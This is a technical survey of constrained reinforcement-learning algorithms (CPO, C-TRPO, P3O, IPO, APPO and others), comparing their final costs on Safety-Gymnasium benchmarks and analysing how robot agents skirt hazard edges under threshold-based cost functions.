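PCPO (projection-based CPO) first takes a TRPO step to increase reward, then moves the result to the nearest policy that it predicts will satisfy the limit. If the first step goes over the limit, the projected policy has a predicted cost of exactly d, so PCPO has the same target as CPO and depends on the same kind of estimate. In tests by Dai and colleagues, its cost was 24.4 on the Point robot's Goal task, but its return was only 3.1, compared with 16.2 for a plain Lagrangian method. On the Car robot's Button task, its cost was 277.3, even higher than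 CPO's.

FOCOPS first solves the constrained problem over all possible policies, then trains the network to match the solution. This avoids CPO's computationally demanding calculations with H. The solution depends on a Lagrange multiplier that FOCOPS learns over time, so Dai and colleagues classify FOCOPS as a primal-dual method. It finished within the limit on all eight of their tasks. The contrast with CPO and PCPO is further evidence that it helps to carry the multiplier over from one update to the next.

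CUP (constrained update projection) also takes a reward step followed by a projection, but uses only gradients. Milosevic and colleagues group it with FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian as methods with Lagrangian-inspired routines. In their tests, these methods got high returns but accumulated large violations during training. CUP also ended over the limit on average.

### C-TRPO: a trust region inside the safe set

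Milosevic and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, change the shape of the trust region. Their method, C-TRPO, measures the distance between policies by

$$D_C = D_{KL} + \beta D_{\phi}$$

where the added term D_φ grows as the new policy uses up more of the margin in cost, which is the gap between the current cost and the limit. The coefficient β sets its strength. Near the limit, even a small increase in cost counts as a long step, while a step that leaves cost unchanged is no longer than before. The agent can therefore keep improving its reward by moving alongside the limit.

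The simplest version to calculate uses a logarithm. If m is the current margin in cost, the added term is approximately half of β times the square of the fraction of m that the update uses. Fitting this inside a trust region of size δ gives

$$\text{increase in cost} \;\le\; m\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\beta}}$$

With δ = 0.02 and β = 1, an update can use at most 20% of the remaining margin. An agent that starts 5 units below the limit can be no closer than 4 units after one update, 3.2 after two and about 0.5 after ten. Cost can keep approaching the limit without reaching it. Milosevic and colleagues used a different function in their experiments, x log x, which makes the permitted increase shrink more slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of m.

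Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealized version of C-TRPO, with continuous training and exact estimates, stays within the limit throughout training and converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint. When the constraint is binding, that policy's cost equals the limit, so C-TRPO doesn't aim for a lower final cost. As β approaches zero, the practical update becomes the same as CPO's.

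With real data, estimation errors can still push the agent's cost over the limit. C-TRPO then reduces cost without regard to reward, as CPO's recovery step does, but it continues until cost falls to 80% of the limit. Under a limit of 25, an agent with a cost of 26 does not pursue reward again until its cost falls to 20. CPO would resume at 25, where the next error could put it over the limit again.

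C-TRPO was tested against nine other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and ten million steps per run. Its returns were close to the best, and it finished within the limit on average. Its total violations over training were notably lower than those of the other methods with high returns. Removing either the new distance or the 80% rule increased violations.

### P3O: an exact penalty

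A fixed penalty on every unit of cost is hard to tune. When Achiam and colleagues tried one on a four-legged robot's circle task, agents trained with a coefficient of 1 incurred huge costs, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 never learned to earn reward.

P3O penalizes only the part of the cost above the limit. In simplified form, it maximizes

$$J_r(\pi) - \kappa \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

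where κ is the penalty coefficient. Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier λ*. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact, because a finite coefficient is enough.

The earlier invented example of a cautious and a direct policy, with a limit of 25 and a λ* of 0.24, shows why.

| Average cost | Return | Score, κ = 0.2 | Score, κ = 0.3 | Score, κ = 1 |
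|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 25 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 55 | 27 | 21 | 18 | −3 |

With κ = 0.2, exceeding the limit still raises the score, and the best policy has a cost of 55. The best policy's cost falls to 25 with κ = 0.3 and stays there with κ = 1. Raising κ further penalizes violations more but gives no reason to go below 25, where the penalty is already zero. At exactly κ = 0.24, every cost from 25 to 55 gives the same score, so κ has to be strictly larger than λ* in this example. The published theorem misses this detail.

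A very large κ can also cause problems. P3O, like CPO, predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's data, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error in the objective grows in proportion to κ. They normalize the advantages so that one value of κ works reasonably well across tasks, and they describe a version that raises κ gradually.

Noise affects where an exact penalty leaves the agent. Suppose that P3O takes one small step per batch. Reward pushes cost up in every batch with strength λ*, while the penalty pushes it down with strength κ only in batches whose estimated cost is over the limit. The two balance when

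$$\text{share of batches with estimated cost above } d \;=\; \frac{\lambda^*}{\kappa}$$

If κ is ten times λ*, this share is 10%. With a typical estimation error of 5.5, cost settles at 18, about 7 below the limit. If κ is 1.25 times λ*, the share is 80% and cost settles near 29.6. In this model, P3O's final cost would equal the limit only if κ were twice λ*.

Zhang and colleagues reported that P3O finished at a cost of 46.2 under a limit of 50 and 0.51 under a limit of 0.5, which they describe as precise convergence to the limit. By contrast, Milosevic and colleagues found that P3O finished well below the cost limit and had the smallest violations during training, but earned less reward as a result.

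### IPO: the margin that a barrier leaves

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) starts penalizing cost before it reaches the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add a logarithmic barrier to the reward objective:

$$J_r(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\log\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big)$$

The barrier strength t is fixed. As cost approaches the limit d, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity, so the best policy always has a cost below d.

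To find how far below, let R(C) be the best return available at an average cost of C. IPO then chooses C to maximize R(C) + (1/t) log(d − C). At the best C, the gain from a little more cost equals the increase in the penalty:

$$R'(C) = \frac{1}{t\,(d - C)}$$

The left side is the price λ from the earlier discussion of optimality. Solving for the margin in cost gives

$$d - C = \frac{1}{t\lambda}$$

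Liu and colleagues obtain the same relation from the optimality conditions. They also prove that the barrier reduces the best value of the objective by at most 1/t for each constraint. In the invented example, the loss is exactly 1/t:

| Barrier strength t | Margin in cost | Average cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.67 | 8.33 | 15.80 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 20.83 | 18.80 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 24.17 | 19.60 |
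| 20 | 0.21 | 24.79 | 19.75 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 24.92 | 19.78 |

Doubling t halves the margin, but a developer can't choose a margin directly because it also depends on λ, which is unknown before training. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise λ to 2.4 and reduce the margin at t = 1 from 4.17 to 0.42. The margin is also smallest on tasks where λ is large, which are the tasks where breaking the limit increases reward the most.

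A margin of 0.21 offers little protection if cost estimates are typically off by 5.5. Keeping the estimate below the limit in 95% of batches would require a margin of about 9, which needs a t of about 0.46 and lowers the return by 2.2. The logarithm is undefined at or above the limit, so IPO also needs a starting policy that satisfies the constraint and a separate way to recover after a violation.

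Liu and colleagues found that a larger value of IPO's barrier parameter, t, led to higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence, and they suggest choosing t by binary search. In one test, they loosened the limit on the number of bombs a robot could collect from 0.1 to 1 per episode. CPO's average rose from about 0.8 at the start of training to 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25. Each earned almost the same reward as its unconstrained counterpart. IPO's barrier always favors a lower cost, whereas CPO's update doesn't favor a cost of 0.25 over a cost of 1.

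In the tests by Dai and colleagues, IPO finished just under the cost limit of 25 on three of the four Safety Gym tasks, but its cost was 60.5 on the fourth, the Car robot's Button task. A barrier sets a margin for the ideal solution, which training may never reach.

### APPO and EPO

Dai and colleagues' own method, APPO, combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. The weight on cost in its policy update is

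$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \sigma\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

where σ is the penalty factor. This resembles the proportional term of a PID controller, but APPO recalculates the weight as the policy changes within an update. The weight becomes positive once cost exceeds d − λ/σ, which is slightly below the limit. With λ = 0.24, σ = 0.05 and a limit of 25, that happens at a cost of 20.2.

When cost equals the limit, the quadratic part vanishes and leaves only λ, so the solution is the same as for the original problem and the early start creates no lasting margin. Before λ reaches its optimal value λ*, Dai and colleagues estimate the remaining violation as (λ* − λ)/σ. By this estimate, if λ is 0.1 too low, cost is 2 over the limit at σ = 0.05 and 0.5 over at σ = 0.2. APPO raises σ whenever violations exceed a tolerance of 1/σ. It finished within the limit on all four Safety Gym tasks, and no other method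 that did so had a higher return.

EPO (exterior penalty policy optimization) trains a separate neural network to set the penalty according to the size of the violation.

### Aiming at the limit or inside it

When the constraint is binding, the ideal solutions of CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP, P3O, APPO and C-TRPO all have an average cost equal to the limit, though C-TRPO approaches it from below. Of the known ideal solutions, only IPO's has a lower average cost, and the gap shrinks toward zero as t grows. If an agent trained with any of the other methods finishes well below the limit, the cause is noise, incomplete training or its settings.

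Training with a lower cost limit gives any of these methods a margin, as it does with PID control. If the real limit is 25, training with a limit of 16 gives an intended margin of 9, whatever the value of λ. In the invented example, this lowers the return by 2.2, the same as an IPO barrier with an equal margin, but the developer doesn't have to guess t.

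## Where final costs land in published results

Most of the methods described so far should, in theory, finish with an average episode cost at the limit. In the newest large comparison, from 2026, about half of the final costs are within 2 of the limit. Very few are that close in older tables, even for the same algorithms on the same tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from how researchers measured the cost.

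### Twelve algorithms on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms on five velocity tasks and four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, all with a cost limit of 25. Each algorithm trained for ten million steps (500 epochs of 20,000 steps) with five random seeds. The reported cost is the interquartile mean over the last 100 epochs, which is the average after dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the values. The table gives the final costs of eight algorithms on six of the tasks.

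| Algorithm | Ant velocity | Humanoid velocity | Hopper velocity | Car Goal | Point Button | Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.3 | 25.5 | 22.6 | 26.8 | 24.1 | 22.0 |
| PPO with PID | 25.3 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 25.1 |
| APPO | 24.5 | 25.3 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 24.3 |
| CSPO | 24.5 | 18.0 | 7.1 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 23.7 |
| CPO | 19.6 | 18.3 | 28.1 | 27.4 | 25.0 | 26.9 |
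| C-TRPO | 18.0 | 15.9 | 23.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 24.8 |
| IPO | 26.6 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| EPO | 13.9 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 24.6 |

In the Point robot's Goal task, all eight algorithms finish with costs between 22.0 and 27.5. In the Ant velocity task, their final costs range from 13.9 to 26.6.

The next table shows how many final costs are within 2 of the limit of 25 (23 to 27), below that range or above it. It covers 81 of the 108 results in the full comparison and includes few from P3O, CUP, PCPO and FOCOPS.

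| Family | Task type | Below 23 | 23 to 27 | Above 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian, PID, APPO, CSPO) | Velocity | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| | Navigation | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Trust-region (CPO, PCPO, C-TRPO, FOCOPS, CUP) | Velocity | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| | Navigation | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Penalty (P3O, IPO, EPO) | Velocity | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| | Navigation | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All | Velocity | 22 | 19 | 5 |
| | Navigation | 1 | 20 | 14 |

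Agents trained with the multiplier methods settle near the limit most often, with 25 of 35 final costs close to it, as expected from integral control. The exception is CSPO, which finishes well below the limit in four of the five velocity tasks, perhaps because the stronger correction it uses there overshoots.

The starting value of λ can also have a lasting effect. CSPO runs that started with λ at 0.1 instead of 0.001 kept leaving part of the cost limit unused and earned lower returns.

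Trust-region methods finish near the limit in only 6 of 27 cases. They tend to finish below it in velocity tasks and above it in navigation tasks. The high navigation costs fit the earlier argument about CPO's noisy gradients. C-TRPO's low velocity costs may be related to its recovery rule, which cuts cost to 20 after a violation.

In theory, IPO's barrier should keep cost some margin below the limit, but its final cost was above 25 in eight of the nine tasks. EPO's cost stayed below 20 in every velocity task and within 1 of the limit in every navigation task.

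Under the strict 2019 rule, 33 of the 81 results fail, 14 of them by 2 or less. In Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 25.49 and a return of 6,415, while CPO has a cost of 18.3 and a return of 6,213. The rule ranks CPO higher, so on their conference poster Belouadah and colleagues list CPO's numbers as the best rival result. But PPO-Lagrangian's cost has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.7, so it is unclear whether its true cost exceeds the limit.

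Cost can also fluctuate during training even when its final value is near 25. Belouadah and colleagues counted the epochs in which cost exceeded the limit, apparently over only the last 70% of training, or 350 epochs. In Ant, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in an average of 122 of those epochs, or about 35%. CSPO exceeded it in 123, but took an average of 5 epochs to return to the limit, compared with 9 for PID and 14 for PPO-Lagrangian.

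### Small changes in speed, large changes in cost

Low costs in the velocity tasks may look like a large safety margin, but the difference in behavior can be tiny. Suppose a body aims for a steady speed and its actual speed varies around that target in a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5% of the speed limit. (These numbers are invented.) The expected cost of a 1,000-step episode then depends on the target as follows:

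| Target speed, as a share of the speed limit | Average episode cost |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1.3 |
| 88% | 8.2 |
| 90.2% | 25 |
| 92% | 55 |
| 95% | 159 |

Slowing down by about 1% lowers the cost from 25 to 15, so an agent that finishes at 15 loses very little distance. An agent that goes 2% too fast can end up at twice the limit.

The returns in Ant are consistent with this. CPO returns 3,056 at a cost of 19.6, and PPO-Lagrangian returns 3,134 at a cost of 24.3. The two returns differ by 2.5%, which is within measurement uncertainty. In Hopper, CSPO has the highest return of the eight algorithms (1,692) and the lowest cost (7.1), while CPO returns 1,639 at a cost of 28.1.

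### The older results

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the older reference, has results for 20 algorithms on six velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks, also after ten million steps with a limit of 25. On-policy means each update uses only data from the current policy. The counts below cover the ten algorithms that limit average cost. They exclude the unconstrained algorithms and those that track or cap the cost of each episode (Sauté, Simmer and early termination).

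For SafePO, Ji and colleagues tested eight safe single-agent algorithms on 20 navigation tasks and the same six velocity tasks. They report cost as a multiple of the limit. The counts use costs converted back from these multiples.

| Source | Task type | Below 23 | 23 to 27 | Above 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belouadah and colleagues | Velocity | 22 | 19 | 5 |
| | Navigation | 1 | 20 | 14 |
| OmniSafe | Velocity | 54 | 1 | 5 |
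| | Navigation | 13 | 9 | 58 |
| Ji and colleagues | Velocity | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| | Navigation | 66 | 15 | 79 |

In both older sources, most velocity costs are well below the limit. Navigation costs are mostly above it in OmniSafe's results and widely scattered in SafePO's. Only 30 of these 348 results are within 2 of the limit, so the older tables alone give little reason to think that agents settle near it.

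Some of the low navigation costs in SafePO come from agents that barely learned the task. In the Ant robot's Push task, for example, all eight algorithms had an average cost below 1, and none earned more than a third of PPO's return.

Ji and colleagues link the scatter of final costs in the navigation tasks to the randomness of those tasks. In the velocity tasks, their results include four cases where a safe algorithm exceeded the limit, although they write that none did. The largest excess was in Humanoid, where TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 2.38 times the limit.

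PPO-Lagrangian appears in all three sources, so it gives a direct comparison. The navigation tasks here are level 1. (Belouadah and colleagues do not give the level, but their returns are far too high for level 2.)

| Task | Belouadah and colleagues | OmniSafe | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 24.3 | 12.1 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid velocity | 25.5 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 24.6 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
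| Hopper velocity | 22.6 | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| Swimmer velocity | 30.5 | 28.0 | 27.8 |
| Car Button | 25.8 | 55.5 | 11.8 |
| Car Goal | 26.8 | 21.7 | 9.8 |
| Point Button | 24.1 | 20.8 | 33.0 |
| Point Goal | 22.0 | 25.8 | 37.5 |

The three sources agree only on Swimmer, where PPO-Lagrangian finishes slightly above the limit in all three. λ adds up the excess cost, so it keeps rising while cost is above the limit. Training should therefore not settle there, and these runs had probably not settled.

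### What differed between the experiments

Belouadah and colleagues ran the older algorithms with OmniSafe's own library, and both groups trained for 500 epochs of 20,000 steps. Neither training length nor completely different code can therefore explain the gap between their results.

The results are based on very different numbers of episodes. In a task with 1,000-step episodes, each result from Belouadah and colleagues covers about 10,000 episodes, from 100 epochs and five seeds. OmniSafe's developers evaluated the agents after training and do not say how many episodes they used for these results. For eight of the ten algorithms, all 64 navigation costs are multiples of 0.02, as averages of whole numbers over 50 episodes would be. The benchmark script lists five seeds, so the developers probably ran ten episodes for each.

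Fifty episodes is a small sample for tasks with random layouts. PPO-Lagrangian's cost in the Point robot's Goal task is 25.8, with a standard deviation of 35. If that is the standard deviation between episodes, the 50-episode average has a standard error of about 5. Chance can therefore move many navigation results outside the range from 23 to 27.

The hyperparameters may also have differed. OmniSafe's developers used the library's default settings. Belouadah and colleagues list their own settings, which for PPO-Lagrangian include ten update iterations per epoch and minibatches of 512 steps. Their Lagrange multiplier has the same starting value and learning rate as SafePO's, so those two settings cannot explain why SafePO's costs are so different.

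In navigation, different settings for the policy update are a likely cause of the difference between the 2026 results and OmniSafe's. On the Goal task with the Car robot, PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 27.7 at a cost of 26.8 in the 2026 results, and a return of 13.3 at a cost of 21.7 in OmniSafe's. A cost difference of about 5 seems too small to explain a return twice as high, so the 2026 agents had probably learned the task better.

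The implementation of an algorithm can affect its results as much as the settings do. Ji and colleagues compared their version of FOCOPS with the original implementation in the Car robot's Button task. Under the same limit of 25, the average cost was about 30 with their code and 150 with the original. The original also reached 53% of unconstrained PPO's return, compared with 4% for theirs.

### Exploration noise

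Chance and settings do not easily explain why the velocity results differ, because the differences are nearly all in the same direction. OmniSafe's table and the 81 results from 2026 share 21 combinations of algorithm and velocity task. OmniSafe's cost is lower in all 21, and its return is higher in 20. For example, PPO-Lagrangian in Humanoid has a return of 6,624 at a cost of 5.9 in OmniSafe's table, compared with 6,415 at 25.5 in the 2026 results.

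Slowing down to be safer would normally lose an agent reward, but moving more smoothly could improve both reward and cost. OmniSafe's agents may have moved more smoothly because they ran without the random noise used in training. During training, an agent picks each motor command at random from a distribution around a mean, so that it can discover better actions. After training, a developer can turn off this noise and always use the mean action. The costs from Belouadah and colleagues come from training epochs, so they include the noise. OmniSafe's developers do not specify, alongside their results, whether they used sampled or mean actions.

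If they used mean actions, exploration noise could account for much of the cost in the velocity tasks. This is an inference from the pattern of results, since neither group tested the same agents both with and without that noise.

The speed example shows how large the effect could be. A body with a target speed of 90.2% of the limit has an average cost of 25 when its speed has a standard deviation of 5% of the limit. If turning off the noise reduced the standard deviation by a quarter, to 3.75%, the average cost would fall to 4.5 at the same target speed.

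Other explanations fit less well. The interquartile mean drops the highest quarter of the values, so if a few epochs have very high costs, it makes the 2026 costs lower than an ordinary average would, which narrows the gap. The speed limits changed between releases of Safety-Gymnasium, but the returns in Ant and Humanoid are similar enough that very different limits are unlikely. Different hyperparameters could have produced better agents in OmniSafe's experiments, but they would have to have helped in the velocity tasks and not in navigation, where OmniSafe's costs were higher in 12 of 16 shared combinations.

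It is less clear why mean actions wouldn't also lower costs in navigation. Unsafe steps there may depend more on the robot's route than on small variations in its movement, so smoother driving would help less. A robot taking mean actions might also get stuck in a hazard that random movements would have freed it from.

If the noise explanation is right, the low costs in the velocity tasks do not contradict the theory of the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier λ using costs from training, when the noise is on, and in the 2026 results those costs settle near the limit. An agent that always takes the mean action is in effect a different policy, and its costs are not used to adjust λ. Its average cost could therefore be 5 or 40 even when the adjustment works correctly.

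### Reaching the limit without earning reward

Agents at the limit do not necessarily get anything in return for their unsafe steps. The 2026 results for the Point robot's Goal task include these:

| Algorithm | Average episode cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| C-TRPO | 24.8 | 19.3 |
| PPO with PID | 25.1 | 6.4 |
| FOCOPS | 30.8 | 15.6 |

PPO with PID has the lowest return of the five, and FOCOPS has the second-lowest return and the highest cost. PPO with PID does just as badly in the Car robot's Goal task, where its return is 6.2 at a cost of 24.6, compared with a return of 27.1 at a cost of 24.0 for CSPO.

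The controller responds only to cost, so it can bring cost to 25 whether the agent drives efficiently between goals or wanders around and happens to cross hazards.

OmniSafe's results suggest that the problem is the combination of PID with PPO, or the settings used for it. In the Point robot's Goal task, PPO with PID has a return of 8.4 at a cost of 25.7, while TRPO with PID has a return of 19.2 at a cost of 21.4. In the Car robot's Goal task, PPO with PID has a return of 10.6 at a cost of 30.7, while TRPO with PID has a return of 25.5 at a cost of 28.9. Ji and colleagues also found that PPO with PID performed poorly, with 31% of unconstrained PPO's return in the Point task and 3% in the Car task, where its cost was 2.47 times the limit.

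In the Car robot's Button task, the cost limit seems to leave agents little room to learn. OmniSafe's unconstrained PPO agent has a return of 17.5 and an average cost of 374, so an agent has to cut that cost by about 93% to meet the limit. In the 2026 results, CSPO meets it with a cost of 23.4, but its return is only 0.7. IPO has the highest return in the counted results, 1.1, at a cost of 34.7. Several agents in these results are within 2 of the limit, but all of them have nearly stopped doing the task.

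### Agents that learn from stored experience

OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* covers agents that reuse stored data from earlier policies. The developers combined DDPG, TD3 and SAC with either a plain or a PID multiplier and tested them on ten tasks with a limit of 25. None of the 60 final costs is between 23 and 27. Forty-one are below that range and 19 are above it.

This evidence against settling at the limit is weaker than it looks, because most velocity agents trained for one million steps and the rest of the agents for three million, compared with ten million in the on-policy experiments. OmniSafe's developers extended training in Humanoid because, after one million steps, the agents had stayed within the speed limit but apparently had not fully learned to run. In Ant, the six constrained versions have returns of 1,271 to 2,410, well below the roughly 3,000 that most of the on-policy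 agents reach.

The evaluations also seem to have been very short. In the four Goal and Circle tasks, 23 of the 24 costs for constrained agents are multiples of one sixth, as averages over six episodes would be. One bad layout can change a six-episode average by several units.

In the Car robot's Goal task, TD3 with a PID multiplier has a return of 27.3 at a cost of 9.5, while PPO-Lagrangian in the 2026 results has about the same return, 27.7, at a cost of 26.8. If this held up over more episodes, it would mean that an agent can do the task equally well with about a third of the unsafe steps, and that the on-policy agents at the limit are some way from optimal. With the plain multiplier, TD3 has a return of only 7.3 at a cost of 33.8.

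## Passing just outside a hazard when cost is charged only inside it

Average episode cost does not show how close a robot came to the hazards it avoided. Because cost is charged only inside a hazard, a robot has some incentive to pass just outside the edge, although the geometry suggests this incentive is fairly weak.

### How the simulator computes hazard cost

At each step, Safety Gym's *engine.py* measures the horizontal distance from the center of a hazard to a single point on the robot, the position of its main body. The robot's width doesn't matter, so a Doggo could put a foot inside a hazard without incurring a cost as long as that point stayed outside.

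Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* documentation gives the next part of the calculation. If the distance D is no more than the hazard's radius R, the hazard generates a cost of

$$k\,(R - D)$$

where k is a constant, set to 1 by default in Safety Gym. This value is zero at the edge and largest at the center, so at this stage it still reflects how deep the robot is.

A setting called constrain_indicator then stops the cost from depending on how deep the agent is in the hazard. Ray and colleagues explain that it makes the total cost 1 if any cost was nonzero and 0 otherwise. The setting is on by default in Safety Gym and, according to the *BaseTask* documentation, in Safety-Gymnasium.

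The default radius in Safety Gym's code is 0.3 meters. A component of OmniSafe (2023) that recomputes costs for agents with a learned model of the environment uses 0.2 meters for the level 1 Goal task. With that radius, the calculation gives:

| Robot's reference point | Cost before the indicator step | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimeter outside the edge | 0 | 0 |
| 1 millimeter inside the edge | 0.001 | 1 |
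| At the center | 0.2 | 1 |

### Vases, pillars, gremlins and speed limits

Pillars, vases and gremlins generate cost when any part of the robot's body touches them, but a near miss still generates none.

A vase can keep generating cost after the robot has moved away. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* documentation, both touching a vase and making it move generate cost in the level 2 Goal task. If one bump sends a vase sliding for five steps, all five steps generate cost.

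Gremlins circle a fixed point, so a robot that passes close to one may be hit a moment later. The settings in *engine.py* include a cost for coming within 0.2 meters of a gremlin, but Ray and colleagues describe only a penalty for contact.

The velocity tasks also have a sharp threshold, but for speed. The current limit for Ant is 2.6222, so it incurs no cost at 2.62 and a cost of 1 per step at either 2.63 or 5. For Swimmer, Safety-Gymnasium limits only the velocity along the forward axis, because the body swims by swinging from side to side, so it can move sideways at any speed without cost.

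### The shortest path around a hazard

Suppose a robot starts 1 meter from the center of a hazard and its goal is 1 meter from the center on the opposite side. The hazard has a radius of 0.2 meters. The shortest path that stays outside runs straight to the edge, follows it for 8 centimeters and then runs straight to the goal. If the robot keeps a margin m from the edge, it follows a larger circle of radius ρ = 0.2 + m, and the length of its path is

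$$L = 2\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + 2\rho \arcsin\rho$$

The first term is the two straight stretches and the second is the arc between them.

| Path | Length in meters |
|---|---|
| Straight through the center | 2.000 |
| Touching the edge | 2.040 |
| Margin of 0.05 meters | 2.063 |
| Margin of 0.1 meters | 2.091 |
| Margin of 0.2 meters | 2.162 |

Near the edge, each centimeter of margin adds about 4 millimeters to the path.

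A longer path does not directly reduce the reward for progress. In the Goal task, Safety-Gymnasium's rewards for getting closer to the goal add up, over a whole trip, to

$$\beta\,\big(D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}}\big)$$

where β is a constant and the two D's are the distances to the goal at the start and end. The sum is the same for every route. A shorter path is better because it takes less time, which leaves more of the 1,000 steps for later goals.

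Keeping a margin reduces return only slightly. A robot that stays 0.1 meters from a hazard travels 2.5% farther than one that touches the edge, so at the same speed it reaches about 2.4% fewer goals, even if a hazard blocks every trip. In the 2026 results for the Point robot's Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 21.8, so a 2.4% loss would be about 0.5. Differences between training runs could easily hide an effect of this size. Real robots have momentum and have to turn, so the loss may be larger than this estimate.

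The incentive to stay close to the limit is stronger in the velocity tasks, because forward movement earns the reward. An agent that runs at 90% of the speed limit covers 10% less ground than one that runs at the limit.

### Steering errors and sensing

A robot that aims exactly for the edge of a hazard will sometimes end up inside it. Agents choose their actions partly at random during training, and even a trained network steers imperfectly, although the simulator adds no noise to the motor commands by default.

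The sensors also leave some uncertainty. In the calculation that OmniSafe uses, the lidar reading rises as the robot gets closer to the center of a hazard:

$$\text{reading} = \frac{3 - D}{3}$$

The lidar reading is 0.933 at the edge of a hazard with a radius of 0.2 meters and 0.930 one centimeter farther out, so the agent has to steer by a small difference. Direction is less precise, because each of the 16 sectors covers 22.5 degrees, or about 20 centimeters at a distance of half a meter. Safety Gym passes part of each reading to the neighboring sectors, which according to OpenAI allows an agent to "weakly localize" an object within a sector. Each sector registers only the closest object of a given kind, so one hazard can hide another.

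Such errors push the best path outward, but the cost limit allows some of them. Suppose a robot passes 20 hazards in every episode and that each accidental entry takes 5 unsafe steps. (These numbers are invented.) Its average episode cost is then 100 times the probability of entering a hazard on any one pass, so a limit of 25 allows it to enter on a quarter of its passes. If its closest approach varies around the target in a normal distribution, the smallest margin that meets the limit depends on the standard deviation:

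| Cost limit | Passes that may enter a hazard | Margin, deviation of 1 cm | Margin, deviation of 3 cm | Margin, deviation of 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 25 | 25% | 0.7 cm | 2.0 cm | 3.4 cm |
| 10 | 10% | 1.3 cm | 3.8 cm | 6.4 cm |
| 1 | 1% | 2.3 cm | 7.0 cm | 11.6 cm |

With a deviation of 3 centimeters, the robot needs a margin of 7 centimeters under a limit of 1 step inside the hazard, but only 2 centimeters under a limit of 25. Under a limit of 50, it can aim for the hazard's edge.

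If the developer turns off the randomness in the robot's actions after training, the same robot may follow its target path almost exactly. It then enters no hazards and has a cost of 0, but it still passes 2 centimeters from the edge of each hazard. A robot can therefore have a low cost at evaluation while keeping very small margins.

### Why a deliberate crossing should go through the middle

A robot that steers perfectly never enters a hazard by accident, so it can use its 25 allowed unsafe steps for shortcuts. An unsafe step at the edge of a hazard has the same cost as one at the center, so clipping the edge saves little distance per unsafe step.

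The table below uses the same hazard as before and assumes the robot moves 2 centimeters per step, which is also an invented number. The shallow route cuts 2.7 centimeters into the hazard. The last column uses an alternative in OmniSafe's code that makes cost proportional to depth and multiplies it by 10.

| Route | Distance saved | Steps inside | Indicator cost | Depth-based cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
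| Along the edge | 0 mm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shallow cut | 7 mm | 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Through the center | 40 mm | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With the indicator cost, the route through the center saves 2 millimeters per unit of cost, while the shallow cut saves 0.7 millimeters. The ideal robot would therefore drive straight through a few hazards directly in its way and pass along the edge of the others. Hazards off to one side are less worth crossing, because driving around them adds less distance.

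In this example, even the best crossings save only about 5 centimeters for 25 unsafe steps, or 2.5 steps out of 1,000. If real agents gain much more from unsafe steps, the reason must be something the example leaves out, such as momentum, the difficulty of steering or clusters of hazards.

The depth-based cost reverses the comparison. The shallow cut now saves 4 millimeters per unit of cost and the route through the center still saves 2, so the robot does best by clipping many edges. Making cost depend on depth discourages the deepest intrusions but gives the robot no reason to stay away from the edge, because the cost outside the hazard is still zero.

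### Evidence from trajectories

The pull toward a hazard's edge is inferred from the reward and cost formulas, not from measurements of trained agents. The published tables of return and episode cost can't be used to test this inference because they don't include agents' distances from hazards.

A direct test would record the distance to the nearest hazard at every step and compare it with what chance would produce. In the level 1 Goal task, eight hazards with a radius of 0.2 meters lie in a square 3 meters on a side. If they do not overlap, the 5-centimeter strips just outside their edges cover 6% of the square. A robot that wandered evenly over the square would spend 6% of its time in those strips, so a picture of a robot near an edge is weak evidence that it learned to skirt hazards. A much larger share of time there would be stronger evidence.

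Researchers with recorded positions could also recompute the cost with a larger hazard radius, such as 0.25 meters, without retraining the agent. A sharp rise in cost would mean the agent had been passing close to the original edges. In the velocity tasks, they could run the same kind of test by recording speeds and recomputing the cost with a slightly lower speed limit.

### Charging for distance

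To make a robot keep its distance, the designer has to start charging cost outside the region where harm occurs. For example, the cost could be zero beyond 0.4 meters from the hazard's center and rise steadily to 1 at 0.2 meters. Each step within 0.4 meters then adds to the episode cost, so moving outward lowers that cost even when the robot is in no danger of entering the hazard.

The cost shaping that Achiam and colleagues used with CPO has a similar effect, because the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state can be high while the robot is still outside. However, they did not design it to test physical distance.

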